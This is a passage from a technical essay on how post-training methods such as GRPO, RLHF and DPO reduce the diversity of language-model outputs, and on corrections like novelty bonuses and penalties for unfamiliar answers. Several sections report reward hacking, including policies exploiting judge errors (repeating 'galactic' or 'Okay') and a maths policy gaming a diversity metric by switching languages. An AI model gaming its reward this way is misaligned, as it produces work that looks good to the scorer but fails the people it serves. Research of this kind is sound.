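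The size of the score gap hardly matters in this example. If the picture scored 0.999 instead of 0.9, the gap and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens any KL penalty relative to the scores, because GRPO rescales the scores but not the penalty. In the first group, the division multiplies the score gap by about 23.

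Real scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes the effect. If unrelated differences between answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 would change the average advantage by only 0.2, compared with 2.3 in the first group. But a small bias would still push in the same direction at every update, while unrelated differences would partly cancel out.

### When every answer gets the same score

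A policy that has lost its variety also loses much of the signal it could learn from. If all eight answers are the same induction proof and score 1.0, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens with a pass-or-fail checker when all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, a problem that *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) calls advantage collapse. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also warns that learning stagnates when the candidates are too alike.

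When near-identical answers get scores that differ only by tiny random errors, dividing by the standard deviation turns those errors into full-sized advantages, so the policy learns from noise. Lambert describes a proposal to drop this division because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or wrong. But hard questions with only a few correct answers would then count for less.

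Equal rewards for correct answers don't protect diversity either. Suppose a checker gives 1 to any correct proof and 0 to anything else, and a group contains four induction proofs, two dot pictures and two wrong answers. Every correct proof has an advantage of 0.58, but the induction proofs have twice the total advantage of the pictures because there are twice as many. Under the simplified update, the ratio of induction proofs to pictures grows from 2.0 to 2.3. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept it at 2.0.

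Lochab and colleagues showed that a policy can lose diversity during training even when the reward does not favour any correct output over another. Their toy policy chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct, and was trained with equal rewards for all correct outputs and no KL penalty. It ended up concentrated on the correct output that had been most probable at the start. When it started with equal probabilities, it collapsed onto whichever correct output had gained an early lead by chance.

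Under the simplified update, the effect is largest when about half of the eight answers are correct, and it disappears when all eight are. In real training, easy problems may reduce diversity the most. Lochab and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Plyusov and others, in which problems the model usually solved caused the strongest concentration among correct answers.

Lochab and colleagues also trained real models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. They kept the correctness reward and added a penalty for spreading probability unevenly among correct solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was up to 10 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO. That is only three of the 30 problems, but it suggests that standard training had been losing solutions the checker would have accepted.

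### Early comparisons of fine-tuning and RLHF

Much of the belief that RLHF reduces diversity goes back to Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version only to imitate example summaries, and gave another further training by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

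The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning, but a third measure, based on whether sentences from different summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

The study also compared summaries of different posts, to see whether the RLHF model had settled into one style. Its summaries were only slightly less diverse than the fine-tuned model's. Best-of-16 sampling with the reward model was at least as diverse as the fine-tuned model on the wording and meaning measures. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the small loss across posts, and something about reinforcement learning must have contributed. Kirk and colleagues didn't report best-of-16 results for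 repeated summaries of one post, where the loss was large, so the reward model's share of that loss is unknown.

Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries of a single post less varied, which is surprising because a very strong penalty should keep the optimal policy close to the fine-tuned model, which was more diverse. The trained policy must have ended up some way from that optimum, so formulas for the optimal policy may not accurately predict what training does in practice.

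Another early analysis questioned whether RLHF reduces diversity more than other fine-tuning does. An influential forum post had described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving the same answers. Many readers attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the model by fine-tuning on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared this model with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer up to 100, the fine-tuned model concentrated on 97 and the RLHF model did not. Across several prompts, neither kind of training consistently produced narrower answers.

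The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They tested a handful of prompts, mostly by measuring how evenly a model spread its probability over the next token. One commenter objected that a model can have many choices at each word and still end every story at a wedding party, and found text-davinci-003's poems far more monotonous than its predecessor's. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of human preferences from that of fine-tuning, because human ratings determined which samples text-davinci-002 imitated.

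### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released copies from every stage of training, which made a much better comparison possible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of these models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks from maths to stories. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using the same kind of measure as the verbalized-sampling tests.

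The study followed three versions of the model. Think learned to reason from 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned weights and was then trained on more varied sources to answer directly. Think and Instruct both went through DPO on preference data, followed by a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

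The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss in Think and Instruct came from supervised fine-tuning, before either model had trained on a reward or a preference comparison. Tulu 3 showed the same pattern on poems, and OLMo-2 and Zephyr also made most of their shift towards predictable stories at this stage. DPO learns from preference data, so biased preferences could account for at most 23 of the 66 points Instruct lost, about a third, and at most 4 of the points Think lost.

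These figures depend on the order of the stages. DPO may have removed little diversity from Think because fine-tuning had left little to remove. If DPO had come first, it might have accounted for more of the loss. The fine-tuning examples also came from other language models, some of which had been trained with RLHF. If a reward model narrowed the range of those models' answers, Olmo could have learned the narrower range by imitating them.

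Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to their training data, and recommend using examples from more than two teacher models. Their explanation is plausible, but Instruct also started from Think's weights, and nobody varied only the number of teachers.

The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity varies by task. On grade-school maths, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, although the reward depended only on correctness. Among the RL-Zero models, those trained on instruction following kept 99% of the base model's diversity, compared with 88% for those trained on coding.

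Some of the lost diversity was among wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. Wrong answers can differ in many ways, and the base model solved 56% of the grade-school maths problems per attempt, while the Think model solved 93%. The researchers therefore measured how much of the decline remained when they compared only correct answers. Less than 10% of the decline remained on one coding test and 38% on another. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for following precise instructions, so most of the loss on those tasks was among correct answers.

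Both Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity on story prompts, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more varied in vocabulary but more alike in content. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. We can't tell from these results whether the base model's extra variety included many good stories or mostly poor ones.

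### Too little variety, or too much

Imitating examples doesn't have to make a model less varied than the examples. Skobelev and colleagues found both too much and too little variety in models' answers to surveys and programming problems, and they give a mathematical explanation. They measure lack of variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match.

If people give two proofs equally often, two of their answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Suppose one training run on a limited sample learns a 60/40 split and another learns 40/60. The splits average to the correct 50/50, but two answers from either model match with probability 0.52, so both models are slightly too repetitive. Now suppose people give one proof 90% of the time, so two of their answers match with probability 0.82. If a model starts at 50/50 and has only reached 70/30, two of its answers match with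 probability 0.58, so it is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues confirmed both kinds of error by fitting thousands of small models to artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. They also proved that the difference in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. A model that fits its data closely enough must therefore have roughly the right variety. These experiments used no reward, so reward can't have caused any of the error.

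The amount of variety that suits the training examples may be far too little for users. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had an LLM judge label features such as the setting and the main character's name. Story variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among chat versions from the same families. The chat versions had also been through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

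In their own supervised training runs, Springer and colleagues found that story diversity fell as models fitted the examples better and as the number of examples grew. Skobelev and colleagues found that more data corrected the variety, but the two results are compatible because in both cases the model moves towards the variety of its training data. Survey responses from thousands of people are varied, whereas the stories in a set of chatbot examples may not be.

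Users can't easily reverse the loss of diversity by raising the temperature. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models put too much probability on a few good continuations. GPT-5.5, for instance, repeatedly named Valparaíso when asked for a random city. Other good continuations were much less likely and mixed in with bad ones, so a higher temperature makes both more likely. The researchers leave open which stage of training causes this pattern.

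### Stories trained against a judge

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a policy for a long time against a learned reward for writing. The studies of Olmo 3 and of fine-tuning provide little evidence on this kind of training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov first trained a large judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, used it to label further pairs, and trained smaller judges on those labels. The policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. They repeated this cycle for hundreds of steps.

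In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained against a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. At the point where the large judge rated the policy's stories most highly, 94% of them had the same opening line. Policies trained against judges that wrote out their reasoning also converged on a style but repeated fewer lines.

This is the strongest case here for blaming a learned reward, because the judge's verdicts were the only training signal in these runs. Even so, it isn't clear evidence of a novelty penalty. A judge that compares two stories at a time has no information about how often the policy uses the same opening for other prompts. If that opening wins slightly more often than the alternatives, training will make it more common, whether it is hackneyed or striking. A judge with no bias against novelty could therefore still produce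 some convergence.

The policies may also have been exploiting errors in the judges. In a run with a reasoning judge, the small judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the large judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. (Only the directions can be compared across the two scales.) This looks like reward hacking, which can make answers uniform even when the judge doesn't score familiar answers higher.

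Raychev and colleagues inspected the stories from only two settings and used no human readers. They also didn't train a policy on random verdicts, which would have shown how much convergence the training loop produces by itself. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 94% comes from the judge's preferences and how much from the training loop.

### Do different models give the same answers?

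Models from different companies might also converge on each other if their rewards and training data have similar effects. Jiang and colleagues tested this by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

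The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers appear to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these claims. The researchers asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. Within individual models, metaphors about time varied the least, so they are a poor guide to open-ended requests in general. The two-group description was also wrong. When the researchers labelled answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% involved weaving, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest.

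The answers to that request still look repetitive after this correction. If anything, one metaphor in 90% of answers is more repetitive than two competing ones. The newer models were only slightly more varied, with a river in 80.5% of answers, sometimes as one option in a list.

The more damaging criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with too low a baseline, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will score far above 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

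A gap remains against this stricter baseline. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The revised version of Jiang and colleagues' paper says that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

The evidence still lacks a comparison with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

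Neither study can show how much of the similarity comes from rewards, because neither follows the same model through training. Models from different companies might respond alike because they were trained on the same web pages, on one another's output, or against rewards that favour similar answers. Testing the Olmo 3 checkpoints on the 100 requests would help to separate these causes, at least for one model family.

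## Two opposite corrections: paying for novelty and penalising unfamiliarity

Some researchers add reward for answers that differ from the others, which should improve quality as well as variety if the original reward undervalued good unusual answers. Others subtract reward from unfamiliar answers because they expect a reward model to make its worst mistakes on them. Both changes have produced better answers, so the success of either one doesn't establish whether reward models undervalue or overvalue unfamiliar answers.

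### Multiplying quality by difference

Verbalized sampling gets more varied answers by changing the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the training reward instead. Their method, Darling, is a version of GRPO in which the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides whether any two of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose that two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug" and the other two are unlike any of the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three and gets 2/3, while the other two jokes get 1. Darling multiplies this figure by the score from an ordinary reward model:

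reward = quality score × diversity

In the earlier group of six induction proofs and two dot pictures, the reward model scored each proof 1.0 and each picture 0.9. Each proof differs from two of the other seven answers, so Darling gives it a reward of 1.0 × 2/7, or 0.29. Each picture differs from six of the other seven, so its reward is 0.9 × 6/7, or 0.77. Darling therefore makes dot pictures more common, whereas plain GRPO would have made them rarer.

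The picture's lead shrinks as pictures become more common. If pictures make up a share p of the answers, a typical induction proof earns 1.0 × p and a typical picture earns 0.9 × (1 − p). The policy would settle where the two are equal, at a p of about 47%. If the reward model scored the picture at only 0.5, pictures would still make up a third of the answers. The bonus has this effect whether the low score was a mistake, in which case it is welcome, or the picture really was half as good, in which case it is wasteful.

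Multiplication also makes the zero point of the scores matter, which it doesn't in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 10 to both scores would raise the picture's final share from 33% to 49%. If the scores are negative, the bonus lowers the reward for the more distinctive answer. Li and colleagues also tried adding standardised quality and diversity scores, which worked nearly as well.

Two Llama chat models were trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the table, the win rate is the share of instructions on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a baseline's, adjusted for length. The writing rating is based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements on a creative-writing test called EQ-Bench. The last column is NoveltyBench's count of different answers per prompt.

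| Model | Win rate | Writing rating | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

On the writing test, the smaller Darling model did best against similarly rated models on originality and on avoiding clichés. LLM judges gave all these quality scores. In a less favourable example from the paper, a user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and adds that they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model's answers are more varied (Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy), but it gives its reasons every time.

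### How much of the gain comes from the bonus?

Darling also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that can amplify noise. For the 8B model, removing that division without adding the bonus raised GRPO's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, about 60% of Darling's improvement. The number of different answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so nearly all the extra variety came from the bonus.

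On the creative-writing prompts of another benchmark, ArenaHard, GRPO won 61.1% of comparisons. It won 68.1% without the division, 69.7% with only the bonus added, and 68.8% with both changes. Each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, so either change could account for the whole gain. If the bonus had helped by undoing a penalty on novel answers, it would be odd for a change unrelated to novelty to help as much. Noisy scores seem at least as likely to have been the problem.

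One of Li and colleagues' comparison methods gives more reward to answers to which the policy assigns low probability, which makes it closer to a direct remedy for typicality bias. It raised the writing rating from 659 to 724 for the 8B model and from 1261 to 1346 for the 70B model, but lowered the win rate on general instructions by three or four points. This fits the idea that a preference for typical text does most harm where many good answers exist, though the judge may simply have favoured less predictable stories.

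### Competition maths, where the checker has no taste

The maths results are stronger evidence that a diversity bonus can help without correcting any bias. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems with a checker that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a separate classifier to detect whether two solutions were equivalent. The correctness score was multiplied by the diversity bonus, so a wrong answer received zero reward however original it was.

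Across four competitions, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt was 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with Darling. The share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% with GRPO and 61.0% with Darling. For the 14B model, Darling's gains over GRPO on these two measures were 1.9 and 10.2 points. The largest gains came on HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions. The 4B model solved 27.1% of HMMT problems within 128 attempts before training, 26.7% after training with GRPO, and 39.2% after training with Darling.

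The checker gives every correct final answer the same mark, so there was no novelty penalty to undo. Better exploration is the most likely explanation. When a policy tries several approaches, more groups contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. The policy is also less likely to lose a rare method before it has learned to use it well. Better exploration could also explain the writing results, so they don't show that the original reward model was biased.

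The measure of diversity must be chosen carefully because a policy can exploit it like any other reward. When Li and colleagues measured diversity by the four-word sequences that responses did not share, the maths policy learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below that of plain GRPO.

### Rewarding novelty within limits set by a vote

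Developers who have neither an answer key nor a reward model can have the policy solve each problem many times, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every attempt that agrees with it. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) show in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* that this can badly narrow a model. They trained Qwen3 4B by majority vote on problems from the 2024 AIME and tested it on the 2025 problems. The share it solved within 16 attempts fell from 30.0% to 18.5%.

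Their own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but pays for novelty among attempts on the same side of it:

reward for a majority answer = 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty

reward for a minority answer = −1 + 0.5 × novelty

To measure novelty, the method converts each attempt's reasoning into a vector. It averages the attempt's mean similarity to others on its side of the vote with its similarity to the closest attempt on either side. It then subtracts the result from 1 and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 within each side. Rewards for majority answers lie between 0.5 and 1, and those for minority answers between −1 and −0.5. A minority answer therefore always receives a lower reward than a majority one, however novel its reasoning and even if it is right.

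Suppose six of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. The other two give different answers, and the more novel of them is correct. Plain voting, with rewards of 1 and 0, gives both minority attempts an advantage of −1.73. If EVOL-RL's rewards for the six majority attempts are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the correct attempt gets −1.29 and the other minority attempt gets −2.03. Training still makes the correct answer less probable, but by less than plain voting does, so the model is more likely to keep producing it until the majority changes.

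Zhou and colleagues tested this by taking the problems where the majority was wrong and measuring the share with at least one right attempt. Over 65 steps of training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with plain voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. In the AIME experiment, the model trained with EVOL-RL solved 42.0% of the 2025 problems within 16 attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy was 17.1%, compared with 4.6% for plain voting.

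EVOL-RL also aids exploration by directly encouraging the policy to spread its probability over more tokens and by allowing larger increases in the probability of rare successes. The novelty reward's contribution depends on the training problems. When the policy was trained on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, removing the novelty reward cut success within 16 attempts on the 2024 AIME from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it was trained on the AIME training problems, removing the encouragement to spread probability reduced performance more than removing the novelty reward did.

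When Zhou and colleagues replaced the vote with a real answer key, all three components together also raised single-attempt accuracy above standard GRPO, by 8.5 points on the 2024 AIME and 7.1 points on the 2025 AIME. As in the Darling experiment, the answer key had no bias against unusual solutions for the bonus to correct.

The paper also proves that a small enough bonus is safe in a simplified setting. The policy maximises its average reward plus λ times the average difference between two sampled answers, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0. If D is the largest possible difference between two answers, the optimal policy gives only correct answers, and uses every correct method, whenever

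0 < λ < 1 / (2D)

The reason is that moving a small share ε of the probability from correct to wrong answers lowers the expected reward by ε and raises the variety bonus by at most 2λDε. A learned reward doesn't guarantee a gap of 1 between good and bad answers. If it scores a good story only 0.1 above a poor one, λ has to be ten times smaller to keep probability from shifting to the poor one, and a developer rarely knows the gap in advance.

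### Curiosity, and extra weight for unusual winners

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty token by token. A small network predicts how each new token will change the language model's internal state, and its prediction error becomes a bonus unless the token was the policy's most probable one. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for a phrase the policy uses often soon becomes small. Novelty is therefore measured against what the policy has recently written rather than against the preference data.

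The bonus mostly affected wording. For Reddit summaries by a small Gemma model, it recovered about 37% of the variety in word sequences lost during ordinary RLHF, but only about 18% of the lost variety in meaning. The reward model's average score was slightly higher with the bonus than without (0.95 against 0.90). This is mildly reassuring, although the reward model's own scores can't show whether it has a blind spot. GPT-4 also gave all four models trained with curiosity higher overall marks on MT-Bench. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between variety and quality persists.

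Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the preferences unchanged but give more weight to pairs whose winning story is unusual. They trained on Reddit stories with DPO and a related method, multiplying each pair's loss by the winning story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt, so a winner at distance 0.6 counts twice as much as one at 0.3. Their best 8B model was about as diverse as the human stories and close in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality fell when there were too few stories per prompt, but better training examples or a small change to the loss fixed this.

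Weighting pairs can't correct biased labels. If readers vote against a strange but excellent story, the story is the loser in its pairs, and the method never trains the model to imitate it. Weighting does give more influence to unusual winners, which are rare and have little effect in ordinary training. With a large enough bonus, Darling can outweigh a low score, whether or not the answer deserved that score.

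### Subtracting reward for unfamiliarity

Yu and colleagues also use prediction error, but they treat it as a reason to distrust an answer. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, to counter the fall in best-of-N accuracy at large N.

To measure unfamiliarity, they take the activations ten layers into the reward model as a representation of each answer, then train a second network to reproduce them. The training data are answers that a small Llama model wrote to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The second network learns to reproduce activations for answers of this kind and makes larger errors on others. The adjusted score is

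reward − λ × (prediction error)²

and best-of-N returns the answer for which this is highest. The computation takes only two extra passes through fairly small networks, and the reward model needs no retraining.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's loads, which is 100 pounds because Raymond does 200 and David does 100. One long, numbered solution calculates David's load correctly but then halves it instead of Sarah's, which gives 50 pounds for Raymond. It then calculates a difference of −50 and drops the minus sign. The reward model put this solution in the 99.8th percentile, but after the method's subtraction the solution ranked 996th out of 1,000.

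The next table compares three ways of choosing among the samples. The first figure in each cell is the best accuracy at any N, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512. The unfamiliarity network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test it on new material.

| Benchmark | Highest reward | Most familiar | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
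| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

Caution removes most of the fall on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, however, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The main reward model, an older one based on DeBERTa, was close to useless on BIG-Bench Hard once N was large, so caution may help a better reward model less than it helped this one.

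Some of the gain probably comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a line with a special marker, and the laundry solution left it out. Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the method rated that solution as unfamiliar, so it may not have detected the bad arithmetic. They also note that on easier problems most samples contain the right answer but not all follow the required format, and that choosing familiar answers filters out those that don't. A simple format check would have been a useful comparison.

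### The price of caution

The penalty applies to every unfamiliar answer, good or bad. In the earlier example, 99 of the hundred unfamiliar candidates are worthless and one is excellent; the excellent answer's true quality and score are both 2. This version adds one familiar answer of quality 1, correctly scored at 1. Without a penalty, best-of-N selects the excellent answer about 10% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, so the average quality is about 0.2. If the penalty subtracts 2 from every unfamiliar answer's score, best-of-N selects the familiar answer unless one of the 99 originally scored above 3. It therefore selects the familiar answer about 87% of the time, which raises the average quality to about 0.87, but it never selects the excellent answer.

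Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for being so conservative that it rejects better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar, but they don't measure how often their own method does the same. Their tests count correct final answers, so an ordinary correct solution counts as much as an ingenious one. On grade-school problems, ordinary correct solutions are plentiful, so the method could discard every ingenious one without lowering its accuracy. To measure this effect, one could label the correct solutions by approach and compare how the rankings of common and rare approaches change.

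The paper's theory assumes that penalising unfamiliarity doesn't sacrifice quality. It represents an answer as a list of features, some familiar and some not. True quality depends only on the familiar features, so an answer can't be good because of something new. The reward model judges the familiar features perfectly and its errors come entirely from the unfamiliar ones, so ignoring those removes the errors without losing any information about quality.

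The theory also fails to reproduce the fall in accuracy that motivates the method. If s is the spread of the reward model's errors divided by the spread of true quality, the average quality of the answer that ordinary best-of-N selects is

best available quality × 1 / √(1 + s²)

With equal spreads, that is about 71% of the best available. This percentage doesn't depend on N, so the selected answer improves as N grows and the best available quality rises. Its quality would fall only if the errors were less well behaved, for example if they were rare but enormous. Under its assumptions, the theory does show that caution can bring the selected answer closer to the best available one.

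The effect of penalising unfamiliar answers also depends on how familiarity is measured. Yu and colleagues don't have the reward model's training data, so they use the language model's own typical answers instead. An answer that the language model rarely gives could therefore lose points even if annotators had rated many like it. Conversely, the paper describes some correct, well-formatted solutions as familiar by this measure but undervalued by the reward model because they were unlike the answers it had learned to score highly. If that reading is right, caution corrected a novelty penalty in those cases by using a different standard of familiarity. But the evidence is a few selected problems, and the reward model may have given the solutions low scores just because they were short.

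### Penalties for named faults

In October, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, proposed a more targeted method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one to a list of faults. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list:

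reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed faults in the answer

A fault leaves the list once the sampled answers no longer show it. An unfamiliar answer with none of the listed faults loses nothing.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on creative writing and counselling. For writing, they used a reward model that the LitBench project had trained on Reddit votes, and for counselling, one trained on psychologists' preferences. In both tasks, when they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The writing benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and averaged 56.0 over the last quarter of training. With the penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and averaged 60.8, though the reward model's score was lower. The counselling benchmark showed the same pattern.

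The reward-hacked answers became extremely repetitive. By the end of training on the writing reward alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay". This loss of variety looks different from a drift towards conventional answers, since "galactic" is irrelevant to most Reddit prompts. The policy learned to repeat features that the reward model overrated. A penalty on unfamiliar text might have caught the galactic stories early on, but it probably would have missed the repeated "Okay", which is a very familiar opening.

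A single "Okay" does no harm, and the reward model can't detect the repetition. The model that proposes the penalties can, because it reads 32 answers together. Dynalize therefore resembles a diversity bonus, except that it discourages only the repetition that the proposer has identified and described. The penalties are also blunt, because an excellent space story loses half a point for using "galactic" if that word is on the list.

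The outside benchmarks used LLM judges, and the main judge for counselling was GLM 5.2, the same model that proposed the penalties. Part of the counselling benchmark also marks down repeated and formulaic phrasing, and Dynalize gained most on that part. Quality scores from a second judge, Kimi K3, also fell when training used the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs, each contrasting a fault-free answer with a faulty one, to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different faults, which suggests that fixing known errors doesn't prevent new ones. The repair was limited, though, because every preferred answer in the added pairs had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could not correct cases where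 that model had underrated a good answer.

### Choosing between the corrections

A diversity bonus is reasonable when high scores are trustworthy. With a proof verifier or an answer key, an unusual answer that passes is as good as an ordinary one, and rewarding variety helps the policy find more unusual answers that pass. With a learned reward, the bonus can make reward hacking worse. If a reward model gives the top score to a worthless answer unlike anything else in its group, Darling applies the largest possible multiplier to it. Darling's good results on open-ended prompts suggest this needn't happen often, but a long training run gives the policy more time to find such answers. Originality rewards for research ideas carry a similar risk, since nobody can quickly check whether an unusual hypothesis is any good.

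Penalising unfamiliarity suits cases where the reward model is weak, many samples are drawn and plenty of ordinary answers are adequate. A homework helper loses little by avoiding an ingenious solution if it also avoids a confident wrong one. The penalty is a poor choice when the purpose of a search is to find something new. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was unlike earlier work and easy to verify, so the penalty could only have hindered the search for it.

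Named penalties work only on faults that recur and that a language model can recognise. They are best suited to stories, advice and other tasks where no checker exists and a learned reward has to stay reliable through a long training run. Because they take effect only after a fault has begun to spread, they do not protect against a single bad answer in best-of-N.

A developer could also combine a diversity bonus with caution, because they compare an answer with different things. Darling compares it with other answers to the same prompt, while caution is meant to compare it with what the reward model has learned to judge. If annotators have rated hundreds of dot pictures, another one may be rare among the policy's answers but still easy for the reward model to judge, so it would earn the bonus and avoid the penalty. If they have never rated one, it would receive both, and someone would need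 to check a sample of the pictures to know which should outweigh the other.
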